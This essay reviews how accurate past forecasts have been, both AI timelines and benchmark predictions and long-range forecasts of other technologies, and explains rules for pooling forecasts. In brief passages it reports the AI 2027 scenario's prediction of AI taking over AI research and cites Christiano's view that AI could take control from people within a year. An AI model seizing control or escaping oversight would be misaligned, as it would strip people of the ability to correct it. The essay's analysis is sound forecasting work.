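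The respondents were mostly people early in their careers who follow AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. In a year of forecasts about test scores, this half was about as accurate as those who expected HLMI later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can predict the same scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagreed in this way when Erdil was arguing that AGI was decades away.

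### Panelists, company leaders and Todd himself

LEAP's panelists forecast later and still fell behind. In the survey of April and May 2026, they forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's December forecast in under three weeks and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

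Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, went through its forecasts and his own.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panelists lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contest problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, average well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
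| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, a level it had almost reached by September 2026. Three of his five forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Only his forecast of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

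His explanation for these errors is more useful than the score. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also added percentage points where he should have multiplied. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. After six months it is 4%, and a forecaster who adds two points every six months from then on would expect 10% two years after the start. The true score would be 32%.

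Among the groups he scored, it was mostly just the heads of AI companies who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code just fits that range, since it came true across his own company within 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that has other AI models check its verdicts, judged well-known predictions much more harshly. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed. They include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The oldest is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723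 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

The two verdicts are compatible. The website picks the most prominent predictions and marks them as failed if they miss their deadlines even slightly, whereas Todd asks how late they were. But his rule comes from 18 months of unusually fast progress and from predictions about the near future. Ten years after Hinton's five-year prediction, radiologists have not disappeared, so it would be a mistake to apply Todd's factor to a leader's five-year prediction about jobs.

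### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest error in the record concerns when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem. In December 2024, the median researcher predicted about 2054. OpenAI's solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, came in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds more open problems.

A median forecast of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. If the typical researcher expected even odds by 2054 and thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given about a 4% chance to a solution by September 2026, and one did arrive by then. Anyone who expected slow progress first and a solution late would have given it a lower chance.

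Todd, who follows the field closely, did no better. He gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. The distinction was reasonable, and many sceptics of AI benchmarks rely on it, but in this case the gap closed within about a year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the result. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

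This miss deserves more weight than the misses on tests, because companies could not have trained on the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. But it comes from a field where a proof is either right or wrong, and AI improves fastest at that kind of work.

### The AI 2027 scenario against events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their 2027 scenario in April 2025. It included dozens of specific numerical predictions, so they could measure how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means that a quantity is exactly on schedule, and 50% means that it has changed half as fast as predicted. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

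The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual system scored 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's was about $65 billion, far above the $38 billion predicted for the leading company.

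The result also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo count. Averaging within categories first gives the range of 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They are also grading their own work, though they disclosed the error and published a spreadsheet of every prediction.

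After 16 months, events had moved at three quarters of the pace described in AI 2027, which was still closer than almost every other forecast of the time. The scenario showed its authors' most likely path, which was faster than their median one, so they expected some slippage. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That is a single measure with a wide margin of error, and the date has not yet arrived for the scenario's boldest prediction, that AI takes over AI research and then improves itself within a year.

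### How much the recent errors prove

Forecasters' recent underestimates of AI progress don't justify moving every AGI date earlier, because the direction of the error can change. In 1985 the record supported moving dates later, and someone who did that would have been right for decades before being badly wrong.

The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of question. Simon, Minsky, Hinton and Musk were too early in predicting when machines would match people in general or replace them in a whole occupation. Steinhardt's forecasters, the XPT teams and the LEAP panel mostly predicted scores on a defined test, and they expected progress to take longer than it did. AGI forecasts belong with the first group. A defender of early dates would answer that the methods of the 1960s had stalled by the 1970s, while today's keep improving as fast as predicted or faster, and the mathematics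 results support that answer. But nobody has yet scored a forecast about a whole profession that came true earlier than predicted.

The recent errors are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they measure one underlying ability. The olympiad results, FrontierMath scores, time horizons and AI company revenue all came from the same run of progress from 2024 to 2026. If that progress had stalled, nearly all of these forecasts would have been too high.

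Effects on the wider economy have arrived more slowly. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated how many Americans would come to see technology as the country's main problem. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that AI becomes more impressive at the speed people with short timelines predict and more useful at the speed people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the exception, having grown faster than even some of the most bullish forecasters expected. Customers evidently find AI worth paying for well before its effects show up in national statistics.

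### How named forecasters changed their dates

A survey's average can change because different people answered, and tracking individual forecasters avoids this problem. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median years for AGI, by which they now mean TED-AI. The medians in the April 2026 row were calculated by subtracting the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

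| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the group's authors gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that the same milestone would be reached before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast date had moved later by almost four years during 2025, then moved earlier by most or all of that amount during 2026.

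Other forecasters followed a similar path. Metaculus's median date for its harder checklist became about three years later during 2025 and has since become earlier again. Amodei and Peter Wildeford, one of the most successful forecasters in competitions, also changed their estimates to later dates in 2025, though Todd changed his to an earlier one. In 2026 almost everyone who published a new date made it earlier, including Erdil, who had been among the most sceptical. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

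Kokotajlo mentioned a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, as a reason for the 2025 delay. Lifland's reasons were errors he had corrected in the group's model and evidence that AI tools had been slowing some programmers down. At the end of the year, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier models had, in significant part because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Eleven months later, METR's report on Anthropic showed that this speedup was larger than they expected.

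A forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because someone who expects to move her date earlier next month has reason to move it now. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to news. In 2021 he had discounted early dates because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them. Kokotajlo's dates have changed direction twice since 2024, which looks more like a forecast that depends heavily on the latest few months of data than like slow learning.

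Mowshowitz thinks that many of November's revisions were overdue, since the companies had been describing their internal pace for months, but he worries that some people are overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. He argues that a faster pace of AI research at Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether an automated researcher could master every other kind of expert work. People who forecast late dates mostly doubt that second step, often because they think it would require data from fields outside AI research. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that.

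### Old dates that still circulate

When forecasts change this quickly, people keep quoting the old dates after the forecasters have revised them. In January 2026 the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. They had compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a newer median or with a model run that used Lifland's assumptions. His median had moved about three years later, but from 2028 rather than 2027, and he had never been confident of 2027.

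The group's correction is now outdated as well. It gives Kokotajlo's median as December 2030, and a reader who finds it today may take that for his current view, although its first lines link to the April update that replaced it. That update was itself out of date by November. Researchers' 2023 estimate of 2047 for HLMI has stayed in use longer, and people still quote it as what AI researchers think.

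## How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Most AI forecasts that can be checked so far looked only a few years ahead. Forecasts about other technologies go back more than a century, and some looked 20 or 30 years ahead, as many AGI timelines do. Researchers who have checked them report success rates from 10% to 76%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they defined success.

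### What counted as a success

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Some came true, such as widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, but others, such as human hibernation for months at a time, did not. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was in the top two categories. About 45% passed. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

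Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They gave odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%, to innovations on a shorter "less likely" list, so Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reasons that they must have put more than 83% on each item in the main list, and probably 90% or more. With 90% on every item and 45% coming true, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The study's main weakness is that nobody in 1967 had asked other experts about the same list, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were. Some forecasts were also too vague to judge, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

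Military forecasters seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge them. A forecast counted as right if anyone in the world had fully tested such a system, put it on sale or started using it, and a partly right forecast earned partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

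Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, which probably raised the score. They also did not count important technologies that no one had forecast, which they consider the study's most serious limitation. Both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide its spending.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter rule. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2010, that meant between 2004 and 2016. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gave longer forecasts a wider window.

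If someone in 1995 expected a technology by 2020 and it arrived in 2005, the forecast is a success under Kott and Perconti's rule and a failure under Fye and colleagues'. Both results can therefore be true, because people may be fairly good at foreseeing which technologies will exist in 25 years but poor at predicting when they will arrive, which is what an AGI timeline predicts.

Of the nine features Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time span made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. But the comparison wasn't randomized, so forecasters may simply have used quantitative methods where good data already existed.

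*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* used the strictest test and found the lowest success rate, 10%. Of 40 breakthroughs that MIT *Technology Review* had predicted, four had reached $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. But a technology can work, and matter a great deal, without selling that much.

### Science-fiction writers as forecasters

Studies of famous forecasters suffer from selection bias, because some forecasters are famous for having been right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing three writers known for their fiction: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored the ones it found. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

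| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | Success rate, counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considers this record "fine", because many of the correct predictions were detailed and not obvious at the time. For example, Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on telephone screens. Heinlein's record is much weaker than his success rate suggests, because his correct predictions include easy ones, such as the absence of time travel. One of his 17 difficult predictions with a clear result was right.

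Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each one the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores therefore show how often the writers' ideas came true, but are weak evidence of how well they predicted timing. Karnofsky's success rates would also be lower if he counted only predictions that came true exactly as written.

Karnofsky also cites two reviews of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on exponential trends in technology. His 1999 predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between true or weakly true and false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Many of his ideas may still come true later, but his dates were less accurate the further ahead he looked.

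Expertise has not reliably improved technology forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reports that fewer than half of the American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and that experts on a technology predicted its future no better than anyone else. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasting, describes German and Austrian surveys from the 1990s in which the experts who considered themselves most knowledgeable were also more optimistic. These results are a reason to doubt specialists' early dates. In the 2022 tournament, however, AI experts predicted AI test scores more accurately than superforecasters did, so the old pattern may not hold for short-range forecasts about AI.

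### A simple trend rule

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods predict dates best. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead the simplest of these methods works. It assumes that a technology's cost will keep changing at its recent average rate. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 with a statistically significant fall in cost. For each technology, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, using only the six most recent years of data at that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

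The rule uses the natural logarithm of the cost, because a steady percentage fall in cost is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, μ, plus a random shock of typical size K. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond multiply the average yearly change over the past m years by τ and add the result to the current logarithm.

The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate over the τ years, which adds τK² to the expected squared error. The average change is also only an estimate, typically wrong by K/√m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds τ²K²/m. Together they give

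expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. In m = 33 years of data, the logarithm of their cost had changed by an average of −0.10 a year (a fall in cost of about 10%), with a standard deviation of K = 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the logarithm should fall by 1.7, and the central forecast is $0.82 × e^−1.7, or about $0.15. The expected squared error of the logarithm is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so its standard deviation is 0.76. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of e^0.76, or about 2.1, in either direction, which gives a range of about $0.07 to $0.32.

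The next table shows how the typical forecast error for a technology as variable as solar panels grows with the forecast's span and shrinks with a longer record.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 33 years of data | Typical error with 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 20 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 4.5 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record goes back. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate of progress.

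In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were larger because shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. A version of the formula that allows for this persistence fits the data well. For solar panels, it raises the estimated chance that the 2030 price will be no lower than the 2013 price from about 1% to 5%. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the rule predicted, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

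The main weakness is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which someone forecasting in 1970 could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their results therefore show how well the rule works for technologies that keep improving, but not how to recognise those technologies in advance.

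In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) considers what would have happened if someone had extended the trends of 1966 over Kahn and Wiener's period. They would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and too little only in electronics.

### Experts against models

In a 2021 *PNAS* paper, Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts from various past years for the costs of six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the actual costs more often. But both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. The sample is small, and most of the six technologies benefited from the same climate policies.

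Some of these models use experience curves, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The reason to use them instead of a trend over time is that companies learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods on past data and found that experience curves did only slightly better, and that both methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Experience curves also need a forecast of production, which is itself uncertain. For a technology with little production so far, even the form of the curve is a guess. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that several defensible forms of the curve gave materially different costs from the same assumed learning rate.

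Experts may help produce better cost forecasts by rating a technology's characteristics than by predicting its costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then use the records of older technologies to convert these ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the actual costs of all three.

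Tamara Savage and colleagues, also in *PNAS* in 2021, studied overconfidence. Experts' ranges for the future cost and performance of technologies too often fail to include the actual value. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on the policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than those who weren't. That is probably an improvement, though the pilot could not show whether the wider ranges would be accurate.

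### Solar power and fusion power

Solar panels became cheaper much faster than most experts expected. Adjusted for inflation, the price per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data collection for energy modelers, notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. In the 2010s, the International Energy Agency's scenario for rapid growth in renewables had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. They already supplied about 7% in 2024, after doubling their output in three years.

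Experts underestimated how quickly the use of solar power would grow, but extending the trend would have greatly overestimated it. Farmer and Lafond, who report the agency's figure, calculated that solar would provide 20% of all the energy people use by 2027 if its growth continued. Electricity is only about a fifth of that energy, so solar would have to supply nearly all electricity to reach 20%, and it will fall far short. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

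Experts have also been too optimistic about nuclear power. For decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Their errors on solar power went in the opposite direction, so no general rule such as "experts are too cautious" would have corrected both.

Fusion power is the best-known technology whose expected arrival forecasters have kept pushing back. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Clarke imagined in 1960 that factories might use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century. There is still no commercial fusion power station. In 2006 the countries building ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, expected to switch it on in 2016, but in 2024 they postponed the start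 of research operations to 2034.

Part of the explanation is money. In 1976, American government planners estimated when a demonstration fusion plant would be ready under several budgets. They projected a plant by about 1990 with the largest budget and no plant at all with the smallest. Actual spending soon fell below the smallest budget. People who criticise the forecast by quoting only the 1990 date leave out that it depended on the largest budget. Readers of AI forecasts can similarly miss the assumption that nobody slows development.

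The other part is more troubling for trend forecasts. Fusion researchers had a good measure of progress, which combines the density and temperature of the hot gas with how long it holds its heat. From the late 1960s to the 1990s this measure doubled about every two years, and physicists knew roughly what value a power station would need. Then progress in the largest machines stalled, because the next step required a reactor that cost many billions of dollars and took decades to build.

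Manufacturers make solar panels in huge numbers and sell every generation, so each improvement helps pay for the next. A fusion reactor, by contrast, earns nothing until it works. Whether a technology earns money while it is being improved may be a better guide to whether its trend will last than how long the trend has lasted already.

### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Most of the evidence on questions without a trend to extend comes from politics. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events one to 25 years ahead. A typical question was whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten years. Every question had a fixed set of answers, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing, which is impossible with Kahn and Wiener's list.

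People often cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond about five years. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the evidence was weaker than that. The "long-term" forecasts in the book mostly covered three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had resolved. Accuracy did decline towards chance, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

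The later forecasting tournaments that identified superforecasters are even less informative about long-range forecasts, because most of their questions covered one to six months. In a footnote quoted in the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Muehlhauser thought the data were at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods. But applying that to forecasts decades ahead means extrapolating from about a year.

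In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer questions, on which experts had made forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with the length of the forecast on subjects where expertise hadn't helped even over short periods. The researchers had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects, on which a forecast of no change is usually right, so this is evidence about the easier kind of long-range question.

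Long-range forecasts outside these studies are often impossible to score. According to Muehlhauser, forecasters rarely gave probabilities and seldom had much incentive to be accurate. In 1964, forecasters predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Forecasts of measurable quantities avoid this problem. In 1980 forecasters expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and it reached about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Both forecasts look excellent, partly because the starting values made up most of the final totals. The predicted increases were too large by roughly a tenth for population and a quarter for carbon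 dioxide.

### What carries over to AGI

An AGI date combines a forecast of something that changes gradually, such as AI's performance on tests, with a judgement about what level counts as AGI. Past forecasts of other technologies have been much more accurate on the first part than on the second.

Suppose a rival source of power costs a third as much as solar panels and its price stays constant. If the cost of solar panels falls at the rate in Farmer and Lafond's example, about 10% a year, it should reach the rival's after ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or about 11 years. With their allowance for persistent shocks, solar has about a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20. The date is this uncertain even though the target cost is known exactly and the record of solar costs covers 33 years.

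If nobody knew whether the rival cost a third as much or a ninth, the central date could be 11 or 22 years away, and better price data would not settle which. AGI forecasters have the same problem, because they disagree about which time horizon, or which score on any other test, would be enough for AGI. They also have much shorter records. A forecaster who extends METR's curve has about seven years of data, or less than three if she trusts only the recent models. If errors in extending that curve behave like errors in forecasting technology costs, mistakes about the rate of progress will outweigh all other sources of error in a forecast for the 2030s.

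Forecasts of computing and information technologies did better than others in three separate reviews, which is a reason to trust trend forecasts more for AI than for, say, new materials. The results also suggest that AGI defined only by cognitive work may be easier to forecast than HLMI, which includes physical tasks. The advantage is modest, because the reviews by Albright and by Kott and Perconti mostly scored whether a technology had appeared by a certain year, not how close the forecast came to the actual date.

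AI currently resembles solar power more than fusion, because companies sell each generation of models and use the revenue to build the next. That favours forecasters who expect the trends to continue for some years. The fusion case is still relevant because the cost of each step could limit progress in AI too. If the next gain required a training run that investors would not fund, a trend that had held for a decade could stop within a year or two, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier data.

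## Methods for combining and weighting forecasts

Combining several people's probabilities or dates into one forecast is called pooling, and it requires a rule for combining them and a weight for each. Statisticians have tested pooling rules on thousands of questions with known answers, so there is much better evidence for choosing a rule than for choosing the weights. For AGI, unfortunately, the weights affect the result more than the rule does.

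### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

In a hypothetical example, Ewa is sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and Femi is sure it will arrive between 2058 and 2062. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, which stays flat until 2058 and reaches 100% by 2062. Averaging their years for each probability puts AGI between 2043 and 2047, a period both of them rule out.

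Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give a similar example and call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". A quantile is the value a person gives for a fixed probability, such as their median year. Averaging quantiles produces a range about as narrow as each person's own, so it doesn't reflect the disagreement between people.

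*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* partly defends averaging quantiles. This method gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a narrower distribution, which can help when the forecasters were underconfident. Experts are more often overconfident, however. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested quantile averages on 49 expert panels, and their ranges failed a standard test of accuracy in 28.

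Averaging experts' medians can also make a single best guess less accurate. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 American samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to the true number, 200.

Averaging years works especially badly for AGI because a few people give extremely distant years, which dominate the average. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead. Only the median gives the same result whether years or probabilities are combined. If half of a group put at least 50% on AGI by 2045, half also have a median year of 2045 or earlier.

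### Three rules for one year

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2030 at 60%, 20% and 2%. The mean is 27% and the median is 20%.

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by first converting each forecast to odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three forecasts become 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. Their product is 0.00765, and the cube root of that is 0.197. Converting back to a probability gives 0.197/1.197, or 16%.

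The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers. The table also shows what happens if the third forecaster says 0.02% instead of 2%.

| Rule | 60%, 20%, 2% | 60%, 20%, 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 27% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 4% |

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each of several rules for combining forecasts gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when exactly one of several accounts applies and we don't know which. For example, if one forecaster assumes that AI will speed up its own development, another assumes steady progress, a third assumes that today's methods will stall, and each assumption is equally likely to be right, the chance of AGI by 2030 is the average of their three estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean in a similar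 situation, where someone knows nothing about a subject and can't tell which expert to trust.

The geometric mean of odds works better when forecasters have seen much the same evidence but disagree about how strong it is. If every forecaster learns something that triples their odds, the pooled odds also triple, so pooling before or after the news gives the same result. The arithmetic mean of probabilities doesn't have this property. However, one very confident forecaster can pull the geometric mean down sharply, which is a problem if that person is merely overconfident, and a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%.

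The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless. But it would stay at 20% even if the third forecaster had excellent reasons for saying 0.02%.

### Pushing the result away from the average

Two people start at 50% on a question. Each then learns a different, independent piece of good news and moves to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of news would be at 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 2.33, so the two together raise them from 1 to 5.44. Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability closer to 0% or 100%.

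Making averaged probabilities more extreme has done well in tests. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that it makes them match reality better. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, applied a related formula with one adjustable parameter to more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), a small adjustment can make a forecast worse but is more likely to improve it.

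Extremizing pushes a forecast away from a starting probability, and for AGI nobody agrees on what that should be. Pushing the 16% from the example away from 50%, with a power of 1.5, gives 8%. But if all three forecasters would have said 5% before looking at any evidence about recent AI, 16% is already an increase, and the same push gives 28%. If their evidence were fully independent, the correct answer would be 73%, because two of the three had moved up from 5%, one of them by a lot. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves more generally that extremizing is substantially better than averaging when the starting probability is known, but that no method using only the forecasts can substantially improve on the average.

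Pushing the probabilities in a published timeline curve away from 50% would also leave the median year unchanged and narrow the range around it. Narrowing the range would be strange for AGI forecasts, since people who forecast technology have usually been overconfident.

### Pooling rules on resolved questions

On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the three rules had these Brier scores, where lower is better.

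| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores about twice as much as changing the rule for combining them. Extremizing, which raises the combined odds to a power above 1, made little difference. A power of 1.5 improved the score slightly and 2.5 did not reliably improve it, but anyone can find a power that would have worked on past questions. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and have been much less so since, so a power that suited the old forecasts could make new ones worse.

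Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*) analysed four years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters, to find out why pooling works. Averaging untrained people's probabilities a month before the outcome improved their Brier scores by about 0.05. Cancelling random errors improved scores by 0.07, but averaging also worsened them by about 0.02 because averages sit too close to 50% and lose some of what individuals know. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log-odds removed most of that loss. Prediction markets did best among methods that need no track record. Among superforecasters, the differences between methods were small and not statistically significant.

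The gains from combining people's separate knowledge were largest shortly before an event, when some forecasters had seen news that others hadn't. Satopää and colleagues write that further ahead, forecasters are "often roughly equally ignorant". They suggest giving people relevant base rates first, then averaging their forecasts on the stretched scale. The longest forecasts they studied looked only about two months ahead, so applying this to AGI is a large extrapolation. Still, the reasoning fits AGI forecasters, who mostly read the same reports.

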